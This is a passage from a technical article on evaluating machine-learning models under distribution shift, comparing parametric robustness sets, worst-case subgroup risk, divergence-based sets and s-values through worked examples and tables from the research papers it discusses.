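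The FDA's documented roles in this work are as a funder of the 2021 paper and a co-author of the 2024 one. The 2021 paper notes that it does not necessarily represent the agency's views. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a law firm's summary, the agency's draft guidance for AI-enabled devices mentions both AUROC and subgroup analysis. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency has also asked how to assess such devices once hospitals are using them. A manufacturer could use AFISP to decide which subgroups to report, but that falls well short of a regulator requiring a worst-case figure over variables that clinicians have named.

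## Named mechanisms with bounded changes

A share limits how much more common any value of the chosen variables may become, but the search determines which values become more common and for which patients. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, by Thams, Oberst and Sontag, requires more from the experts. The experts name the mechanism that may change, meaning the way one variable depends on its causes. They also give a formula for the change, with one or more adjustable numbers, and set bounds on those numbers. The test then searches for the worst case within the bounds.

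Their running example is a simulated hospital where a model diagnoses a disease from two inputs, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test and, if so, the result. Half of the patients are sick. Doctors order the test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and sick patients get somewhat higher results on average. The model calls every untested patient healthy and calls a tested patient sick unless the result is quite low. Its error rates follow from this setup:

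| Patients | Fraction of all patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, tested | 13% | 69% |
| Healthy, not tested | 37% | 0% |
| Sick, tested | 37% | 7% |
| Sick, not tested | 13% | 100% |
| All | 100% | 25% |

Most of the errors occur in patients whose doctors made the less common choice, so the model relies heavily on doctors testing the right people.

### Shifts on the log-odds scale

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 27% has log-odds of about −1, 50% has 0, and 73% has about +1. Write $\eta(Z)$ for the log-odds that a doctor orders the test ($W=1$) for a patient with fixed variables $Z$, and $\sigma$ for the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. Thams and colleagues add a shift function $s$ to the log-odds:

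$$P_\delta(W=1\mid Z)=\sigma\big(\eta(Z)+s(Z;\delta)\big),\qquad s(Z;0)=0.$$

Only $s$ has to follow a formula, so the existing habits, $\eta(Z)$, can be arbitrarily complicated. With $s=\delta_0$, the log-odds of testing change by the same amount for every patient. With $s=\delta_0+\delta_1Y$, where $Y$ is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, the change can differ between the two groups. The uncertainty set, which Thams and colleagues call a robustness set, comes from letting $\delta$ take every value within the bounds. It can cover changes in several mechanisms at once, such as testing and patients' ages.

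The shifts are measured in log-odds because equal steps in probability can be very unequal changes. Adding ten percentage points raises a 60% chance to 70%, a modest change, but raises a one-in-10,000 chance to more than one in ten. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises them to about 80% and about 2.7 in 10,000. Experts don't have to work in log-odds themselves. If $s$ is a single number, each overall testing rate corresponds to exactly one value of $\delta$, so a doctor can specify a fall in that rate from 20% to 15% and a computer can find the $\delta$ that produces it.

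For variables that aren't yes-or-no, the method requires a conditional exponential family,

$$P(W\mid Z)=g(W)\exp\big(\eta(Z)^\top T(W)-h(\eta(Z))\big),$$

where $T(W)$ is a summary of $W$, $g$ is a baseline, and $h$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The shift again goes into $\eta$. Any variable with a finite list of categories fits this form automatically. A continuous variable such as age fits only if its distribution is, say, normal or gamma, which is a real assumption.

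### Reweighting and where it fails

A tester can estimate the loss under any one of these shifts by reweighting. For a yes-or-no variable, the density ratio is

$$w_\delta=\frac{P_\delta(W\mid Z)}{P(W\mid Z)}=e^{\,s\,W}\,\frac{1+e^{\eta(Z)}}{1+e^{\eta(Z)+s}}.$$

Suppose doctors become more willing to test healthy patients, raising the log-odds of a test for them from −1 to 0 and the probability from 0.27 to 0.50. Each tested healthy patient then gets a weight of about 1.86 and each untested one about 0.68, while sick patients keep a weight of 1. The model's error rate rises from 25% to 33%.

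The doctors' decisions depend on the disease itself, so this isn't a covariate shift. The share of tested patients who are sick falls from 73% before the change to 59% after it, so a test order becomes weaker evidence of disease. Reweighting still works because the test set records who was sick.

Large weights make the estimate unstable, as with the rare Swahili requests, and for a continuous variable they grow quickly. If age is normally distributed and the shift raises its mean by three standard deviations, a patient three standard deviations above the old mean gets a weight of 90. Thams and colleagues work out a simple case in which the loss equals the shifting variable. For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, the variance of the reweighted estimate from $n$ cases is $\big(e^{\delta^2}(1+4\delta^2)-\delta^2\big)/n$. That is about $13/n$ at one standard deviation, $924/n$ at two, and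 roughly $300{,}000/n$ at three.

For yes-or-no variables the weights are much less extreme, and in the paper's simulations of test ordering the reweighted estimate stayed close to the truth even for large shifts. A second difficulty, which affects both kinds of variable, is that finding the worst shift means maximising the reweighted loss over $\delta$, and this function can have many separate peaks. Such problems are generally NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them in reasonable time when there are many parameters.

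### A quadratic approximation to the loss

Thams and colleagues therefore replace the true loss, as a function of the shift, by a quadratic function that matches it near the original data:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

They call $g$ the shift gradient and $H$ the shift Hessian. These are the slope and curvature of the loss at $\delta=0$, and the tester can estimate both from the test data without computing any weights. In an exponential family with $s=\delta$, the derivative of $\log P_\delta(W\mid Z)$ is $T(W)$ minus its expected value. Multiplying this by the loss and averaging gives a covariance. For a single yes-or-no variable,

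$$g=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,W\mid Z)\big],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}\big(\ell,(W-\mathbb{E}[W\mid Z])^2\mid Z\big)\big].$$

The slope measures whether the model does worse on tested patients than on otherwise similar untested patients. To estimate it, the tester fits one regression that predicts the loss from $Z$ and another that predicts $W$ from $Z$, multiplies the two prediction errors for each patient, and averages the products. The tester needs only the model's losses, not the model itself.

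In the laboratory example, with the same shift for every patient, the covariance is 0.136 among the healthy, for whom a test leads to errors, and −0.183 among the sick, for whom a test prevents them. The average is −0.024, so a little more testing helps slightly. The curvature is 0.074. If the log-odds of testing fall by 1, the approximation gives an error rate of 25.2% + 2.4% + 3.7% = 31.3%, and the true rate is 30.8%. If they fall by 2, the approximation gives 45% and the true rate is 39%. If they fall by 4, it gives 94% and the true rate is 48%, because a model that classifies every patient as healthy is still correct for about half of them.

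The approximation is meant for small shifts. For a single shifting variable with $s=\delta$, the error is at most half the squared length of $\delta$ times the largest change in curvature between the original data and the shifted distribution. This bound shows when the approximation fails, but a tester can't easily use it as a safeguard, because measuring the curvature at the shifted distribution requires the reweighting that the method is meant to avoid.

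The benefit is that the worst case becomes easy to find. The tester has to maximise the quadratic over all $\delta$ no longer than a bound $\lambda$. This is the trust-region problem, and specialised algorithms solve it in polynomial time even when the surface curves upward in some directions and downward in others. When the solution lies on the boundary, it satisfies

$$(\nu I-H)\,\delta=g,\qquad \|\delta\|=\lambda,$$

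for some number $\nu$ at least as large as every eigenvalue of $H$. Apart from a degenerate case, a search over the single number $\nu$ finds it, however many parameters $\delta$ has. The method also accepts any other single quadratic constraint, so experts can allow larger shifts in some directions than in others.

### The face-image experiment

Thams and colleagues tested the search on a model that guesses gender from pictures of faces. They chose this task because people often use it to study bias, not because they endorse it. They needed to know the true effect of each shift, so they used synthetic faces. An image generator trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced faces to match a list of attributes such as age, baldness, glasses and lipstick. The researchers set how each attribute depended on others, so they could change any dependency, generate new faces, and measure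 the classifier's accuracy directly.

Eight attributes could shift. Each had a separate parameter for every combination of its causes, making 31 parameters in all, and the parameter vector's length was capped at 2. The search was repeated on 100 simulated test sets of 1,000 images each, once with the quadratic approximation and once by maximising the reweighted loss with a standard optimiser.

The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.2% to an average of 87.4% under the shifts that the approximation found, and to 88.9% under those from the reweighted search. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96% of the runs, and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for the search. In one typical run, its shift was more damaging than all 400 random shifts of the same size. Under that shift, older women were bald more often (11% instead of 5%), older men were bald less often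 (46% instead of 62%), and young women were slightly less likely to wear lipstick. The classifier evidently uses baldness and lipstick as signs of gender.

The reweighted search also underestimated accuracy under the worst shifts it found, predicting 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%. On the shifts that the approximation had found, reweighting was as accurate as the approximation, so it wasn't at fault as a way of measuring. The search was probably picking shifts that gave heavy weight to a few images the classifier happened to get wrong. With 31 parameters and 1,000 images, there are many such shifts to choose from.

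Results for larger bounds point to a better procedure:

| Bound λ | Accuracy, shift found by approximation | Same shift, estimated by approximation | Same shift, estimated by reweighting | Accuracy, shift found by reweighting | Same shift, estimated by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
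| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

Finding the shift with the approximation and then measuring its effect by reweighting gives an accuracy estimate within about two points of the true value at every bound. But when the bound is large, this procedure no longer finds the worst shift. At a bound of 10, it gives an accuracy of 62.5%, although the reweighted search found shifts that bring accuracy below 60%.

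This is good evidence that the computation works on small shifts, but not about expert judgement, since the experimenters wrote the true mechanisms themselves and let nearly all of them vary freely. An expert would also struggle to say whether 2 is a sensible bound. A length of 2 could mean one parameter moving by 2, which takes a probability from 50% to 88%, or all 31 moving by about 0.36 each, which takes it from 50% to 59%.

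### The objection to worst-case groups

In the hospital example, Thams and colleagues compare their bounds with the groups that a share allows. They hold the proportion of sick patients fixed and look for the worst group when who gets tested changes. Since 27% of healthy patients have a test and 27% of sick patients don't, a group with a share of 27% or less can consist entirely of these two kinds of patient. In such a group, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. A share of 20%, which sounds reasonable in advance, therefore tests the model against a hospital that could not exist.

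The problem begins well before 27%, as the same arithmetic shows for larger shares:

| What may change | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| Groups with a share of 75% | 36% | 64% | 68% |
| Groups with a share of 50% | 54% | 46% | 53% |
| Groups with a share of 27% or less | 100% | 0% | 16% |
| Log-odds, no bounds | 100% | 0% | 16% |
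| Log-odds, sick and healthy may differ by at most 1 more or less than before | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Log-odds, same change for everybody, overall rate falls by at most 20 points | 11% | 49% | 69% |

At a share of 50%, doctors already test healthy patients more often than sick ones. Raising the share makes the change smaller but never alters its direction. No share limits the safety test to a general cutback in testing, which is the change a hospital manager might expect.

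The last three rows come from an imagined conversation with experts. In each round, the experts see the worst shift and the model's accuracy under it, and they narrow the set of allowed shifts if that shift is unrealistic. In the first round nothing limits the shift, and the experts reject the result as absurd. In the second they limit how differently doctors may treat the sick and the healthy, and the worst case becomes a hospital that tests nobody. In the third they allow only a limited overall rise or fall in testing.

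Bounds like these can also change which model a developer picks. A developer worried about changes in testing habits might predict disease from age alone, because that model's performance doesn't depend on which tests doctors order. In a version of the simulation that includes age, Thams and colleagues found that the age-only model is better only if testing falls a lot. Over shifts of up to 1.5 in log-odds in either direction, the model with test information has the lower worst-case loss.

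The objection is sound, but the hospital example is a favourable case for it. The single chosen variable has two values, and the model fails mostly on the rare combinations, so a moderately sized group can consist almost entirely of failures. Thams and colleagues call the two approaches complementary.

### Changes that a formula leaves out

A defender of worst-case groups can answer that a formula excludes realistic changes along with absurd ones. Suppose the hospital starts a screening programme that tests half of its healthy patients, while its doctors treat the sick as before. Accuracy falls to 67%, below the third round's worst case of 69%. If the programme reaches 90% of the healthy, accuracy falls to 53%. The third round excludes both cases because its formula raises or lowers testing for everybody together. A group-based test with a share of 50% includes the first case even if nobody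 thought of screening.

The bounds can also exclude realistic changes. The third round's formula can describe a hospital that tests every patient on admission, but that change is larger than the bounds allow. The model's accuracy at such a hospital would be 62%.

A more flexible formula could include the screening programme, as the second round's formula does for the smaller version. The face experiment went further, with a separate parameter for each combination of causes. But a flexible formula with wide bounds would again allow a hospital that tests only healthy patients, so the experts still have to decide how much freedom to allow. The imagined conversation makes this decision look safer than it is. Worst-case accuracy rises from 16% to 50% to 69% as the experts discard shifts, so a developer who wants a good number has a reason to keep discarding them. Showing experts the shifts without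 the accuracy figures, or fixing the bounds before running the test, would reduce that temptation.

The same trade-off appears in recent work on conformal prediction, which gives a range of likely answers instead of a single one. In *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026), the analyst chooses a family of possible shifts in advance. A broader family protects against more shifts but widens the ranges, and enlarging it doesn't help if the analyst is wrong about what is shifting.

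### Later versions of the idea

The closest extension evaluates decisions instead of predictions. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, estimate the worst result of a treatment policy when experts know what causes what but not how strongly. They write each uncertain variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, put lower and upper bounds on the weights, and use an optimiser to find the worst combination. They argue that the method of Thams and colleagues doesn't carry over to policies, because it would have to list every possible treatment for every combination of causes.

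The bounds can come from data. Avery and colleagues fit the equations separately to parts of a dataset, such as different cities, and take the smallest and largest value of each weight. This gives experts a starting point, which they lack when setting a bound on the length of a 31-number vector, but the resulting bounds cover only as much variation as the past data contain. They report more accurate evaluations than with sets based on overall distance, especially when the range of possible mechanisms is wide. Their strongest assumption, they say, is that the causes of each uncertain variable are known.

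*Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) plots worst-case error against the strength of random changes to causal mechanisms. A regression model that uses all informative variables gets worse quickly as the changes grow, while one built to follow the causal structure stays stable. Random changes are simple to generate, but the face experiment suggests they understate the worst case, since a deliberate search found a shift that did more damage than any of 400 random ones.

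### When the named mechanism is the wrong one

Two different mechanisms can produce the same change in the recorded data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music service. Recorded activity may fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because a faulty step in the data pipeline fills in zeros for active customers, who are no more likely to cancel than before.

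Leest and colleagues estimated the model's performance in both situations by reweighting older data, which assumes that the customers changed. They measured performance with the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cancellations and false alarms. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when customers' behaviour really had changed, and by 0.16 when the pipeline was at fault. In the second case, correcting for the wrong mechanism was less accurate than assuming no change, which would have been off by only 0.09.

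Correcting for only one of two shifts also leaves an error. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) simulates shifts in both the inputs and the responses to them, using exponential formulas much like those above. Even the exact density ratio for the inputs would not correct for the change in the responses. Weighting for both shifts restored the coverage of the prediction ranges, but the formulas had the right form in these simulations.

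Thams and colleagues warn that their method's worst-case loss may also be "overly optimistic and misleading" if the specified shifts miss important changes in the real world. The method requires the relevant variables to be in the data. In the face experiment, it could make baldness rarer among older men, but it could not represent a new camera that changes how the same faces look.

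## The case for uncertainty sets that cover every variable

Testers who work from a list of variables find only the failures that whoever wrote the list thought to look for, and they can't tell from the result that anything is missing. Sometimes a relevant variable isn't available. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, points out that lenders in the United States may not ask loan applicants about their race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination law. A lender's tester may therefore be unable to include race in $W$, even if it matters a lot.

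The alternative is to let the distribution of every variable shift and limit only the total size of the change. Most of the mathematics comes from work on robust training.

### Reweighting every kind of case

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure the size of a shift by an f-divergence. For a fixed model, the worst-case risk is

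$$\sup_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(M(x),y)] \;:\; D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho\Big\},\qquad D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big)\Big].$$

As in importance weighting, the ratio $dQ/dP$ is a case's weight, but it now depends on the correct output as well as the inputs. The function $f$ is convex and equals zero at 1, so the divergence is zero when every weight is 1 and grows as the weights move away from 1. The radius $\rho$ is the largest divergence the tester allows.

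Duchi and Namkoong mostly work with the family $f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}$. At $k=2$, the divergence is half the average squared distance of the weights from 1. A smaller $k$ penalises large weights less and so gives a larger set. For $k>1$, the search over distributions again reduces to a search over one threshold:

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{\,k/(k-1)}\big]^{(k-1)/k}+\eta\Big\}.$$

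This is the CVaR formula with the losses above the threshold raised to a power, which gives very large losses more weight. Letting $k$ go to infinity gives a plain limit on the share.

Because $Q$ can change how often each output occurs with a given input, these sets include some outcome shifts, which a test over covariate shifts excludes by definition. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 points, then gradually rotated the rule that links inputs to labels without changing the inputs. Ordinary training gave the lowest average loss when the rule did not change. Under large rotations, the classifier trained against the largest set did best, although its training used no information about what would change.

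The sets can also protect groups that nobody has labelled. Suppose that nine-tenths of the data centre on 0 and one-tenth on 10. The single value with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 1. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, as the share shrinks towards zero, the robust answer approaches the value that minimises the highest error of any group, which here is 5.

Reweighting still can't produce some outcome shifts. For example, after a medical society changes its threshold for high blood pressure, the correct answer for some records is one that no similar record in the test set has, so no choice of weights can produce it.

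These sets also have the same problem as averages of the worst individual losses: when the tester simply counts failures, only the total matters. Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of the test cases. Since $f$ is convex, the cheapest way to raise the failure rate is to give all failures one higher weight and all successes one lower weight. For $k=2$ the worst failure rate is then

$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

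up to a maximum of 1. For a language model that fails on 2% of requests, that is 16% at a radius of 0.5. The formula is different for other choices of $f$, but the worst case still depends only on $p$. The full joint set can add something to the ordinary average when losses vary in size, as errors in a drug dose do.

### Changing the inputs alone

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong avoid this problem by putting all the inputs, and nothing else, in $W$, so that the search uses the conditional loss instead of individual failures.

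A line fitted to simulated data illustrates the difference between searching over the joint distribution and searching over inputs alone. The points on the right make up 85% of the data and are noisy. The remaining 15%, on the left, have no noise but follow a different slope, which the ordinary fit misses. A search over the joint distribution mostly picks out the noisiest points on the right, so it overstates the risk and misses the group on the left. A search over inputs alone closely approximates the true worst-case loss.

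This version covers groups that the tester cannot name, if the correct output depends on the inputs in the same way in each group. This assumption is plausible when human annotators choose $y$ by looking only at $x$. It is less plausible for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, because income and location also matter and may be missing from the data. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* therefore includes an extension that allows for hidden causes, but the resulting bound is only as tight as the assumed limit on their effect.

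### Moving cases beyond the test data

Every set so far reweights existing cases, so none of them reaches beyond the support of the test data. Transport distances remove that limit. They treat a distribution as a pile of sand and measure the least total cost of reshaping it into another:

$$D_c(Q,P)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(x',x)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan for how much of the pile to move from each old case $x$ to each new case $x'$, and $c$ is the cost of moving one unit, often the squared distance between the inputs.

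Suppose a model fails on two of 100 test cases, and four of the other cases are each 0.5 away from an input it would get wrong. Moving those four cases to those inputs raises the failure rate from 2% to 6%, and the squared distance moved, averaged over all 100 cases, is $4\times0.25/100=0.01$. The new inputs don't have to be in the test set, so this kind of search can find a failure on slightly blurred photographs even when all the test photographs are sharp.

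Duchi and Namkoong grant that this freedom is attractive but note that the computation is difficult and that exact methods exist only for restricted kinds of problem. The tester must also decide what "near" means. A change of lighting alters nearly every pixel, so it is large in pixel distance even though a person barely notices it. Choosing a distance, like choosing a list of variables, requires judging which changes are likely, and experts may find the distance harder to choose.

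### How small a change does the damage

All these methods need a radius or a share, and few people can say what radius suits a hospital or a chatbot. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) cites the difficulty of choosing a plausible size in advance as a reason to ask instead how small a shift could push the loss past a limit. The certificate of robustness gives this minimum for group sizes, and other measures give it for shifts in general.

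Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask this about statistical findings, such as whether a treatment effect is positive. They look for the nearest distribution under which a quantity $\theta$ becomes zero:

$$s=\sup_{Q}\;\exp\{-D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(Q)=0.$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the member of the $f_k$ family at $k=1$. An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift would be enough, and 0 means that no reweighting would do it. To apply the measure to a model, let $\theta$ be the expected loss minus the limit $r$. Gupta and Rothenhäusler's formula for averages then becomes

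$$s=\inf_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda(\ell-r)}\big].$$

They also define a directional s-value, for which only one named variable, or one named set of variables, may shift. The only change to the formula is that the conditional loss replaces the loss:

$$s_W=\inf_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda(\mu(W)-r)}\big].$$

The language model fails on 1% of English requests, which are 80% of the total, and on 6% of the rest. With a failure limit of 3.5%, if only the mix of languages may shift, it has to reach an even split, and the directional s-value is 0.80. If everything may shift, the s-value is 0.995, because making the existing failures slightly more common is enough to reach the limit, and that shift is about 47 times smaller in divergence. With a limit of 7%, the directional s-value is zero, since no mix of languages can produce that failure rate.

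Gupta and Rothenhäusler show a similar gap with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe built to have nearly identical regression lines. All four have a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of about 0.002.

| Dataset | s-value, everything may shift | s-value, only X may shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The points in the second dataset follow a curve, so a different range of X would flatten the fitted line. In the first dataset, they scatter around a straight line, and only a shift in the scatter itself could flatten it. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a warning, though they mainly expect people to use s-values for ranking. They also say the overall version may be very conservative.

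Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine reweighting with transport. Each test case may move from $x$ to $x'$ and receive a new weight $w$. Their stability measure is the cheapest combination of moves and weights that brings the loss up to $r$:

$$\mathfrak{R}(r)=\inf\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\theta_1\,w\,\|x'-x\|^2+\theta_2\,\varphi(w)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\ell(M(x'),y)\big]\ge r,\;\;\mathbb{E}[w]=1\Big\}.$$

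The first term is the price of moving a case and the second the price of reweighting it, with, for example, $\varphi(w)=w\log w-w+1$. Correct outputs can't move. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, only reweighting remains and the measure reduces to the one behind the s-value. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, only moves remain. With the same $\varphi$, the problem has the dual

$$\sup_{h\ge0}\Big\{hr-\theta_2\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell_h(x,y)/\theta_2}\big]\Big\},\qquad \ell_h(x,y)=\max_{x'}\big\{h\,\ell(M(x'),y)-\theta_1\|x'-x\|^2\big\}.$$

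The number $h$ works as a reward for each unit of loss. Each case moves to the point $x'$ where the reward minus the penalty for moving is greatest, and its weight grows exponentially with that difference. For a neural network, finding the best $x'$ is the same problem as finding an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. The algorithm finds only approximate solutions, so it may miss a perturbation with a smaller penalty and make the model look more stable than it is.

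Blanchet and colleagues' main experiment used US census survey data from California, with 2,000 people for training and 2,000 others for evaluation. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using three methods: ordinary training, adversarial training (which perturbs the inputs during training), and tilted training (which gives more weight to high losses). Adversarial and tilted training both made the network markedly more stable. Adversarial training did best when moving cases carried a small penalty, and tilted training did best when reweighting them did. They found the same pattern in data on health insurance and on deaths from COVID-19.

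These results mainly show that the measure responds as it should, since each method did best against the kind of shift it was designed for. The limit on the loss, a cross-entropy of 3.0, was also extreme. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69, so the search looked for conditions under which the network would be confidently wrong on average.

A second experiment is better evidence for a search without a list. Blanchet and colleagues let one feature move at a time and ranked all the features by how little perturbation it took to raise the error rate to 40%. For both the network and a logistic regression, the indicator for "American Indian" was among the five most sensitive. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group on which it did worst. Adversarial training on that one indicator improved the worst group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial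 indicators did. Nobody had to suspect that indicator beforehand. (The formal definition treats cases as points in a continuous space, so the search may have set a yes-or-no indicator to values that describe no real person.)

### Why adding variables never lowers the worst case

At a fixed share, the narrow and broad sets form a strict order. Write $R_\alpha(W)$ for the worst-case risk when $W$ contains the chosen variables, and suppose the tester adds another variable, $B$. The old conditional loss is an average of the new one:

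$$\mu(W)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(W,B)\mid W\big].$$

The function $(t-\eta)_+$ is convex, so applying it to an average gives at most the average of applying it to each part. For every threshold $\eta$,

$$\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(W)-\eta)_+\big]\;\le\;\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(W,B)-\eta)_+\big].$$

Taking the lowest value over $\eta$ on each side gives CVaR on each side and preserves the inequality, so $R_\alpha(W)\le R_\alpha(W,B)$. Repeating the step, with $W$ and $B$ among the inputs and no negative losses, gives

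$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]\;\le\;R_\alpha(W)\;\le\;R_\alpha(W,B)\;\le\;R_\alpha(x)\;\le\;R_\alpha(x,y)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\alpha}.$$

The last inequality comes from setting $\eta=0$ in the formula for $R_\alpha(x,y)$.

Holding a variable $Z$ fixed can't make the worst case worse, because it leaves fewer groups to choose from. The worst group must then contain the same fraction of the cases at each value of $Z$, $\mathbb{E}[h\mid Z]=\alpha$. Any group that meets this condition also makes up the fraction $\alpha$ of all cases, so it was already available when $Z$ could shift.

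This comparison is with a test in which $Z$ is free to shift. Fixing $Z$ can raise the worst-case risk compared with a test that leaves $Z$ out altogether. Suppose a model fails on 10% of cases that have exactly one of two independent, evenly split attributes and never fails otherwise. Choosing one attribute to shift and ignoring the other gives a worst-case risk of 5%, because cases with and without the chosen attribute fail equally often. Choosing one to shift and fixing the other gives 10% at a share of 25%, because the tester can pick different cases for each value of the fixed attribute.

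In another invented example, attributes A and B are independent and each is present in half of the cases, so 25% of cases have both. The model fails on 30% of the cases with both attributes and on 2% of all others.

| What may shift | Worst group | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or an irrelevant attribute | any quarter of the cases | 9% |
| A | half of the cases with A | 16% |
| A, with B fixed | a quarter of the cases with B, all having A, and any quarter of those without B | 16% |
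| A and B | all cases with both | 30% |
| Everything, including the outcome | all the failures, and enough successes to fill the group | 36% |

If a model fails on 30% of a group that makes up a quarter of its users, an expert who names only A will report a failure rate of 16%. An expert whose list contains neither attribute nor anything related to either will report the average, 9%. No group of that size can have a failure rate above 36%, which is the average divided by the group's share of users (9% ÷ 0.25).

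That upper limit doesn't depend on any variables. For any group $G$ that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the test population, whether or not anyone has recorded what distinguishes it,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid G]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell\,\mathbf 1_G]}{P(G)}\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\alpha}.$$

At a share of 1%, this limit is uninformative for a model that fails on 2% of requests. But if a model fails only once in 10,000 cases, the limit guarantees that it fails on at most 1% of the cases in any group that makes up 1% or more of the total. Establishing a failure rate this low with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 random test cases without a failure. A developer with that much data may prefer this guarantee to a list of variables that might be incomplete.

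### Whether broad sets are too pessimistic

The usual objection is that sets like these contain shifts that will never happen. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) observes that if any shift is allowed, a very small one can usually change the sign of a statistical result, and concludes that analysts need to restrict the class of shifts. In the example with A and B, the group with a 36% failure rate contains every case the model got wrong. No ordinary service will receive exactly that group of cases unless somebody seeks them out.

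The ordering makes the objection of Thams and colleagues more serious. In their simulated hospital, letting test orders alone shift at a share of 20% already led to a hospital that tests only healthy patients, with an error rate of 84%. Letting everything shift at the same share raises the error rate to 100%. In the satellite-image study, Li and colleagues found that adding the correct label to the metadata made every model's worst case considerably worse. Some kinds of building are harder to recognise, and the search can fill the worst group with them.

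The broad figures are also hard to explain. Duchi and Namkoong can say which groups a share covers, but they describe the link between group size and a general divergence radius as hard to determine. They offer no firm rule for choosing $f$ or $\rho$. One of their suggestions is to tune both on a small dataset from a group known to do badly, which again relies on expert knowledge. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong also accept that a set over all inputs may be too conservative, and suggest allowing only some variables to shift, such as the location of photographs in a mostly western collection.

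A defender of broad sets can reply that a developer can notice when a result is too pessimistic, but not when the set omits a variable. A developer who sees 36% can look at the worst group, notice that some of its failures have nothing in common, and discount the figure, but one who sees 16% has no reason to look for B.

This reply is convincing for sets over all the inputs. A tester who reports 16% for the chosen variables and 30% for all the inputs shows how much the list may be missing, and others can ask which variable explains the gap. The reply is much weaker for the joint set. When the loss only counts failures, the joint figure depends only on the average failure rate and the share, so testers can't judge the list by how far its figure falls below the joint one. And if every product gets an alarming number, buyers and regulators will probably learn to ignore it.

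### The cost of estimating many variables

The ordering applies to the true worst-case risks, but testers have only estimates. With A and B as the chosen variables, a tester has to estimate four averages. If there are 50 yes-or-no attributes and the tester doesn't know which matter, the attributes form 1,225 pairs with four combinations each, or 4,900 combinations in total. In a test set of 200 cases, each combination has about 50 cases. Even if failures were unrelated to the attributes and the overall failure rate were 9%, a few combinations would have failure rates above 25% by chance.

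Checking the selected group on held-out cases removes most of these false alarms, but it can't find a bad group that the search missed. Regression methods tend to average out failures in small groups, so adding variables can lower the estimated worst-case loss even though it can't lower the true one.

Theory suggests that the amount of data needed can grow quickly with the number of variables. In the guarantee that Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong prove for their training method, the error with $d$ inputs and $n$ training examples shrinks at best like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as much data with one input and 1,024 times as much with nine. The method did better in their experiments, and they suspect the guarantee is too conservative. The bound that Li and colleagues prove for testing does not directly worsen as inputs are added, but it loosens if irrelevant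 variables make the loss harder to predict.

Repeated measurements would help, but they aren't possible when each case is a patient with a single outcome. If several annotators label each case, the tester can average the loss for that case, and the error then shrinks with the square root of the number of cases or of labels per case, whichever is smaller. If a language model's answers vary from run to run, submitting each prompt several times averages out the noise from that variation.

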